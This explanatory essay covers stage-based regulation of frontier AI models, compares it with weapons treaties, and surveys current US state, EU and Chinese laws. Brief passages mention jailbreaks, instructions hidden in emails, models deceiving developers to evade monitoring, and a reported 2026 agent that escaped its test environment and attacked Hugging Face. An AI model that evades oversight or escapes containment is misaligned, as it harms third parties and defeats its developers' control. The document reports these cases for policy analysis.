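# Regulating frontier AI by stage: training, testing, release, transfer and use

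## Frontier models, their stages and the ways law can attach to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A single model can write software, answer questions about medicine and law, translate, and operate a computer. Governments take a particular interest in these models because the same skill that helps a bank find flaws in its software can help a thief find them, and because developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. One response is stage-based regulation, which sets separate rules for separate steps in a model's life, such as training it, testing it, releasing it, transferring a copy or using it.

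The word "frontier" can refer to models at the cutting edge or to any model above some level of danger. Toner and Fist drew this distinction in 2023, when they wrote up a series of workshops run by two Washington research centres, CSET and CNAS. The two categories of model overlap less over time, since a model that led the field three years ago is no longer at the cutting edge but can still do most of the harm it could then. Toner and Fist preferred the cutting-edge sense for lawmaking, because governments know least about the newest models.

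### One model, from planned training run to daily use

Before a company trains a new frontier model, there is no model yet, only a data centre full of specialised chips and a very large collection of text, images and other data that staff and contractors have cleaned and sorted. The company owns the chips or rents them from a cloud supplier such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Spending on that scale takes planning, and because the company has to reserve chips in advance, it knows roughly how many calculations the training run will take. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should therefore estimate the total before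 the run begins. If the estimate crosses a legal threshold, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training is still under way.

Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a large set of random numbers. Software gives it a stretch of text, has it guess the next word or word fragment, compares the guess with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later guesses. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. They are stored in a file that would fit on a few portable drives. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware to run it can use the model and change it.

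Post-training turns the raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions, declines some of them and works through hard problems. Engineers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which a program or a human rater rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and they test it between rounds. This phase needs fewer chips and more people than pretraining, though its share of the computing has grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that when lawmakers first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99 percent of a model's computing. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 percent. A regulator who looks only at pretraining will miss a growing part of the training that gives models their abilities.

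Developers test their models throughout development, and more intensively before release. They also let in outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a research group that measures how well models act on their own. Developers and outside testers mainly use capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that test whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability in real software. Outside testers typically use the model through an online connection and never hold its weights.

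A company may well be using a model internally before launching it. Staff can access the model on the company's own servers, use it on their code and may have it help build its successor, while outsiders learn little about any of this. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a newsletter author cautious about new regulation, still considers it practical, at least in principle, to require a company to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. It is less clear who would set the criteria.

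Release takes two main forms. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model as an online service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. (Strictly, ChatGPT is a system that combines one or more models with a chat window, web access and content filters.) *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls this gives the developer, who can monitor customers, slow them down or cut them off, and patch or retire the model. With open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Researchers and small companies gain a model they could not have afforded to train, but the developer permanently loses those controls. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), safety training is then the only safeguard that still applies, so it matters greatly whether it survives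 further training by others. A developer can also choose a partial release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. Weights can also change hands without a release, through a private sale, a leak or a theft.

After release, other people may change the model or build on it. A business customer may train it further on its own records, or build a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A competitor may train a second model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The original test results do not apply to the resulting models and systems, and the legal duties mostly do not carry over either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than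 a third of the computing that went into the original.

The last stage is use. A person or a company sends a request, and chips combine it with the model's weights to produce an answer. Most of the good or harm that the model does happens at this stage. Use can also add to a model's abilities, because many recent models do better when they get more computing time per question. Developers keep updating a model after release, which sends it back through post-training and testing. The Commission deals with this by treating everything from the start of the large pretraining run onward, including the developer's own later changes, as the same model.

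### The kinds of rule

Lawmakers have about half a dozen tools for any of these steps, and all of them are old.

| Kind of rule | Example from another field | What it could look like for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | EU law forbids advertising prescription medicines to the public | Outlawing the development of "superintelligence", as some American proposals would |
| Numerical limit | US rules cap a nuclear plant worker's radiation dose at 50 millisieverts a year | A ceiling on the calculations that go into one training run |
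| Licence | An experimental aircraft needs a special US certificate before anyone may fly it | A permit to train a model, or to release one |
| Duty to test | A drug company must run trials before it may sell a new drug | Capability evaluations before release |
| Duty to report | An airline must notify US investigators of an accident immediately | Notice to a regulator that a large training run is coming |
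| Liability | Patients whom a defective drug injures can sue its maker | Damages from a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster |

Liability takes effect only after somebody has suffered harm, although the prospect of it may make a company careful sooner. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes support for licences to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to address only after they happen. Licences can also apply at more than one stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and its partner OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Alternatively, a government could require a licence only for release, and refuse it to a developer that had trained the model insecurely.

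Bans may be the hardest tool to draft, although they look the simplest. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. Reporting duties require the regulator to know much less in advance. For that reason, Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that a register of large models was ready to put into law, but that licences to train models and compulsory danger tests were not.

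### Model, use, company or harm

Each of these rules needs a trigger, a fact that determines whom or what it covers, and people disagree about which fact to use. A model-based rule depends on a property of the model, usually the amount of computing used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A use-based rule depends on what somebody does with the model, such as hiring, lending or practising medicine. Lorica's default is use-based and applies existing law sector by sector. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users can neither detect nor fix a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in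 training. They add that use-based rules can be very burdensome. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a firm might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

They prefer entity-based regulation, which covers a company because of what it is or spends, and suggest a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They contrast drugs with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after it is sold, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A harm-based rule applies only when a danger is grave enough. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft of this kind from October 2026. It would let the US government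 block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan separate what triggers a regime from what the regime then requires. The model, use, company or harm determines who or what a rule covers, while the stage determines when the obligation falls due. For example, if a rule requires any company spending over $1 billion a year on AI to test a model before its own staff may use it, the company is the trigger and the stage sets the timing. Regulating by stage is therefore not really an alternative to the other four bases, since every stage-based rule needs one of them. The alternative to regulating by stage is a regime with a single checkpoint, either at release or at the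 point of use.

### The 2023 proposal

The best-known early case for regulating frontier models throughout their life cycle is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a white paper with 24 listed authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies. It argued that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would fail to address some of the gravest dangers, and gave three difficulties as the reason.

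The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" calls one obstacle to regulating these models the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly, though other researchers dispute this. Users have also found new abilities after release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step made it better at many problems. A regulator who tests a model only once may therefore pass it before anybody has found a dangerous skill.

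The deployment safety problem is that safeguards on a deployed model do not reliably prevent harm. Users have found prompts, called jailbreaks, that get models to do what their developers trained them to refuse, and an attacker can hide instructions to an AI assistant inside an email. Whether an output is harmful may also depend on context the developer cannot see, since the same copywriting can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

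The proliferation problem arises because advanced models cost far more to create than to use. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create. That February Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the file on public websites. A Stanford team then spent under $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT, though the copy fell short of the original.

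A licence for release alone would come too late if thieves could take the model beforehand, or if the company was already using it in-house. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might need to license development as well. They pointed to experimental aircraft and to the US Select Agent Program, under which people who hold dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection. They thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities and did not want it for the models of 2023. They also worried about burdens on small firms and about industry gaining influence over regulators. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and a short summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, called suspicion about this healthy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that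 governments should decide before development which systems nobody may build, because a laboratory may learn only from its own tests that it has built something dangerous, and by then somebody can steal it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes all three difficulties: capabilities that emerge unpredictably, safeguards that users can get round by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps (though this has become harder), and open weights that nobody can recall. The proposed licence has had little success, at least in the United States. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, describes state laws built on published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, yearly independent audits. It also describes bills in Congress that would require evaluation before release but have not passed.

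Arms control came to a similar division in a different way. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and each prohibition applies at a different stage and often to a different offender. How well do such lists work, and what do they leave out? What do the laws now in force require of an AI developer at each stage? Can anyone outside the company detect a training run, judge the results of a test, or find out what staff are doing with an unreleased model? What can still be controlled once the weights have been transferred? And do checkpoints make sense for a technology that has parts with many uses and that strangers can take apart and recombine after the last checkpoint?

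## How weapons treaties restrict activities

Weapons treaties differ in which activities they restrict. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, CNAS, 2023) sorts them by the stage at which they apply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies earliest, because it tries to keep most states from acquiring the technology behind nuclear weapons. Bans on land mines and cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter many small bombs) don't restrict the underlying technology, but they forbid developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Other treaties allow production but cap the number of weapons, and some agreements restrict only how soldiers may use a weapon in war.

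### The activities each treaty covers

In the table, "ban" means the treaty explicitly forbids the activity. "Implied" means a member could hardly carry out the activity without breaking another of the treaty's bans, and a dash means the treaty does not restrict it.

| Treaty | Research | Develop | Test | Produce | Acquire | Stockpile | Transfer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968): five nuclear-weapon states | – | – | – | – | – | – | Ban | – |
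| Non-Proliferation Treaty: all other members | – | Partly | Implied | Ban | Ban | Implied | Ban on receiving | Implied |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | – | Ban | Implied | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Implied |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | – | Ban | Implied | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Blinding-laser protocol (1995) | – | – | – | – | – | – | Ban | Ban |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | – | – | Ban | – | – | – | – | – |
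| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | – | Ban | Implied | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | – | Ban | Implied | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| New START (2010) | – | – | – | – | – | Cap on deployed arms | Ban | – |

None of the eight treaties bans research. Britain's 1969 draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have outlawed research aimed at producing such weapons, but the prohibitions in the final text begin with development. Work on a dangerous germ looks much the same whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon, and states wanted to keep studying weapons that an enemy might use against them.

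The line between development and production can also be unclear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but does not mention development, which is why the table has "partly" there. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that manufacture would include building a prototype or making components useful only in a nuclear explosive. His statement left it somewhat unclear whether the treaty also forbade design work on paper.

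### Why the lists differ

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons, but it does not mention using them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed the use of gas and germs in war, and the convention leaves that agreement in force. But Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Protocol on the condition that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. For them it was in effect a promise not to strike first, and they could keep weapons ready to retaliate. The convention prevents this by banning possession. Using a weapon also requires having it, and in 1996 the convention's members declared that any use would in effect violate the convention too.

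The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they may not transfer them to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make, acquire or receive nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. No treaty could have made the five give up their weapons in 1968, so the drafters restricted the spread of nuclear weapons, which the five themselves wanted to stop.

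The United States and Russia both meant to keep their long-range nuclear arms, so New START set numerical limits. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. Both could keep producing weapons, and stored warheads did not count toward the warhead limit. To keep the counting simple, each bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

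The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans only nuclear explosions. A state that wants a new type of warhead will usually want to explode one before relying on it, so the ban slows development without the treaty having to define "development". States may still run computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Testing is treated in nearly the opposite way in AI regulation, where developers are usually criticized for doing too little of it. A nuclear test mainly helps the state that wants the weapon, whereas a capability evaluation can also show a regulator what a company has built.

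The treaties on chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions ban almost everything from development to use, and they forbid helping anyone else do what they ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans military preparations to use chemical weapons. Members of all three treaties must destroy the weapons they already have. The deadline is four years for mines and eight for cluster munitions, though members can ask for more time to destroy cluster munitions. A ban on use alone would have been weak protection, because mines are cheap and last for decades, and an army that has a depot full of them when a war starts will be tempted to lay them.

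### Which of them still hold

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and all four have nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most states have still behaved as if the treaty applied, and North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025.

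New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending its cooperation with inspections, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly as many members but no inspectors. According to CBW Events, a working group was still drafting text in 2026 about what discussions of verification might cover. The next conference that could act on its work is due in 2027. The blinding-laser protocol, in force since 1998, has more than 100 members.

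Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, all because of the threat they see from Russia. Leaving takes six months' notice, and a state at war when the six months end remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine could not leave while at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no provision for suspension. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban.

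### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre explain this uneven record with two conditions. States have to want the restraint, and the restraint has to be workable.

Whether states want to restrict a weapon depends on how useful they think it is, weighed against how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians along with soldiers, or makes war more likely. Lamberth and Scharre compare nuclear weapons with chemical weapons, which are far less destructive. Countries with nuclear weapons will not give them up because nothing else does the same job, but most governments can do without gas. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier version of the argument, adds that gas still has military use, since it forces the enemy to fight in masks and protective suits. The paper draws on the legal scholars Sean Watts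 and Rebecca Crootof, who each studied past attempts at arms control and treated a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor.

States also want restraint because they fear retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led the other to violate them too. The legal form of an agreement seems to matter much less. An informal arrangement among exporters has limited the spread of missiles, and Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War without any agreement. According to CNAS, it did so after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one.

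For a restraint to work, both sides have to know where the line is, and states have to be able to keep the rule and find out whether others are keeping it. It also helps if few countries have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union managed some very complicated treaties during the Cold War, but only two governments had to accept them, and the treaties limited what each side built in peacetime rather than what it did in battle.

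Much of the evidence comes from the decades around 1900, when governments tried to restrain new industrial weapons. A Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread poison gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. The declaration technically allowed this because its drafters had pictured gas being delivered by projectile and banned only that method.

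The bombing and submarine rules failed for another reason. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade bombarding "undefended" towns, on the assumption that a defended town could protect itself, but for decades air defences could do little to stop bombers. The submarine rules required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew to safety before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War and found that even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a submarine on the surface. In the Second World War Britain and Germany both spared cities at first, but this restraint was fragile because a crew could break it by accident. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint was gone within weeks.

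The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Its drafters set no limit on a laser's power or wavelength, to avoid guessing how the technology would develop. Lamberth and Scharre count the protocol as a success so far, and CNAS concludes that bans on new weapons work better when they are based on a weapon's purpose.

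That argument is only partly convincing. The 1899 gas declaration also referred to purpose, and it failed. Its phrase "sole object" left room for a shell that carried both gas and shrapnel, a gap that the laser protocol closes by including weapons with several functions. The laser ban was also easy to keep because, as CNAS points out, armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which achieves much the same thing. The protocol does not cover blindness that a laser causes incidentally, for example when a soldier uses it against a tank's sights, and it does not ban developing or producing blinding lasers. Since no army seems to have wanted the weapon very much, its history is weak evidence of whether a test of purpose would hold for one that armies did want.

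### Do complete bans last better?

Lamberth and Scharre also argue that countries at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on gas is easy to understand and violations are easy to see, whereas a rule about which towns a bomber may attack requires a judgement each time, and each side suspects the other's judgement. CNAS lists complete bans on cluster munitions, mines, exploding bullets, blinding lasers, and chemical and biological weapons as having largely worked, and partial limits on aircraft and submarines as having failed.

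A ban can be complete because it applies in all circumstances, or because it covers every activity from development to use. The claim is about the first kind. The laser protocol is complete in that sense, although it restricts only use and transfer. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only use, and it mostly held between the great powers in the Second World War. Japan used gas in China, which could not respond in kind, and CNAS notes that Germany used gas extensively, but never against powers that could retaliate. The stockpiles that the Protocol left legal were probably part of the reason it worked where it did. So even if the claim is right, it does not follow that a treaty must cover every stage.

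A more serious problem with the comparison is that most armies could do without the weapons on CNAS's list of successes, whereas aircraft and submarines were decisive. The two researchers themselves say that usefulness makes restraint hard, so the partial rules may have failed because of what they regulated and not because they were partial. CNAS suggests that a total ban on aircraft or submarines might have done better, but there is some evidence against this. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine, and France, whose navy was weaker, refused. A complete ban is easier to obtain on a weapon that few states need, so the existing bans are a biased sample.

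Some bans that look complete also have exceptions. CNAS acknowledges this for mines and cluster munitions, where the drafters wrote the exceptions into the definitions. The cluster convention does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The convention therefore permits some weapons that can find their own targets while banning cruder ones.

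Governments have also violated the complete bans. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the founding documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin in 2017. In the biological case, the ban on use has held, as far as anyone knows, but the ban on possession has not. Governments can break a ban on possession for years before anyone finds out.

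The mine withdrawals are the most recent test of a complete ban. The convention had held for a quarter of a century, but most of its members faced no invasion in that time. When some came to fear one, they could not lay even a fenced minefield along a border without breaking the convention, so they left it. All five states that withdrew are still bound by a weaker 1996 protocol, which allows anti-personnel mines but requires them to be detectable and, unless troops fence, mark and watch the minefield, to destroy themselves. For these states, the partial rule has outlasted the complete one. The same could be said of two nuclear treaties. The 1987 agreement between Washington and Moscow that banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles collapsed in 2019, while New START's limits ran until 2026.

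During a war, a simple prohibition is probably easier to keep than one that depends on circumstances. In peacetime, complicated limits can work for a few parties that can watch each other. Neither kind lasts long once enough members decide they need the weapon, and a total ban that the relevant states never accept restrains nobody. For example, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using and threatening to use them, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

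### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade trying to decide which of these activities to restrict for weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the protocol on blinding lasers. Once someone switches on such a weapon, its sensors and software control the attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who launched it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. These weapons need not contain AI, but AI enables them to recognise more kinds of target and can make their behaviour harder to predict.

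The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a common text. In its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the only outright prohibitions concern use. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, or one whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The draft uses softer wording for earlier stages, where states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. That list omits development, though states must take the prohibitions into account when they design and develop such weapons.

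The draft regulates development through duties to check weapons. Before deploying a weapon, and afterwards where relevant, states should review whether its use would be lawful and test it in realistic simulations. They should check it again after any modification that significantly changes how it selects targets. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". These provisions look more like the rules for frontier models than the mine ban, because they call for evaluation before release and again after a substantial change.

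The bans on manufacture and stockpiling depend on a judgement about use. A state may build a weapon if it believes that some lawful use exists, and it will nearly always believe this about a system that could be sent against warships in an empty sea. Lamberth and Scharre's reasoning implies that this is the weaker way to draft a ban, because it permits the weapon in some circumstances and lets each government interpret those circumstances for itself.

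The experts also chose a different test from the one in the laser protocol, basing their definition on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's closing session in September 2026, the chair told delegates that the definition "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on purpose. A capability test is harder to evade because a government cannot escape it by declaring that its drone was meant for surveillance. It also covers far more weapons, many of them legitimate, so the definition alone cannot determine what to ban.

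Under either test, the rules apply to weapons. The December draft describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, so an image-recognition model or a frontier model is outside the definition until somebody connects it to a weapon. Türkiye's delegate went further at the closing session, stating for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data.

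The group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026, after late changes. At a preparatory meeting that month, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions and thought autonomous weapons had big advantages, including under the laws of war.

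In November the convention's members met for their five-yearly review conference. Campaigners including Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted any binding instrument to forbid autonomous weapons that target people, a position it had set out in August (ICRC, 2026). Austria, Brazil and five other countries formally proposed opening negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

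UN talks on "killer robots" ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Yeni Şafak). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

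Most of Lamberth and Scharre's conditions are unfavourable to an agreement on autonomous weapons. The countries that lead in these weapons expect to gain from them, and rivals cannot easily tell from outside how autonomous a drone is. Lamberth and Scharre thought in 2023 that it might be easier to ban a weapon before armies had come to rely on it. That time is running out, since activists report that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that choose their own targets. The number of parties also makes agreement harder. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend a binding protocol, but the convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

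## What laws in force require at each stage

The laws that govern frontier models mostly require companies to write documents and show some of them to the public or a regulator, whereas weapons treaties mostly prohibit things. The table lists the main laws. New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, but they do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act | China: generative AI measures |
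|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | August 2023 |
| Covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
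| Before or during training | Published safety framework | Published framework; company details on file | Company details on file; published framework from 2028 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing the model will | Lawful training data |
| At release | Public report, on release day at the latest | As California | As California | Evaluation, risk reduction, documentation | Security assessment and filing before launch |
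| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | As California | As California | No separate duty | None |
| After an incident | Report within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | Report "without undue delay" | Stop illegal output, correct the model, report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines under data and cybersecurity laws; suspension of the service |

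### California

California's SB 53 (full text in *California SB 53*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model and stay in the lower tier.

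A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it keeps unreleased weights from being stolen. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

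The statute sets no minimum level of safety, so a company that writes a lax framework and follows it complies. Once the framework is public, however, breaking it is a violation, and a company that materially changes it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers have to report little more than the release date, the languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Release means making the model available to third parties, which includes publishing the weights but excludes giving the model to an outside tester. Developers may publish the report at the same time as the model, which gives people outside the company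 no time to act on it before release.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A developer that made no assessments would have nothing to send, though it might then be breaking its own framework, which must explain how it assesses this risk.

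A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. One kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

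A case from July 2026 shows how much this leaves out. An agent built on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment on its own initiative and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). California's law would probably not have required a report unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes, or the attack had endangered lives or a billion dollars of property.

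Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the statute sets them only for large developers. A smaller developer must publish its release report and report incidents, but faces no fine under this chapter for failing to do either. The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on these risks at any frontier developer, large or small, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation themselves.

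### New York and Illinois

According to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment of March 2026 removed the ban on release and replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law.

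The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's in a few places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A large developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. The office can also make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without another vote.

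New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current "disclosure statement" on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and nothing about the model's safety. Unlike a licence, the filing does not need anyone's approval under the Act. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

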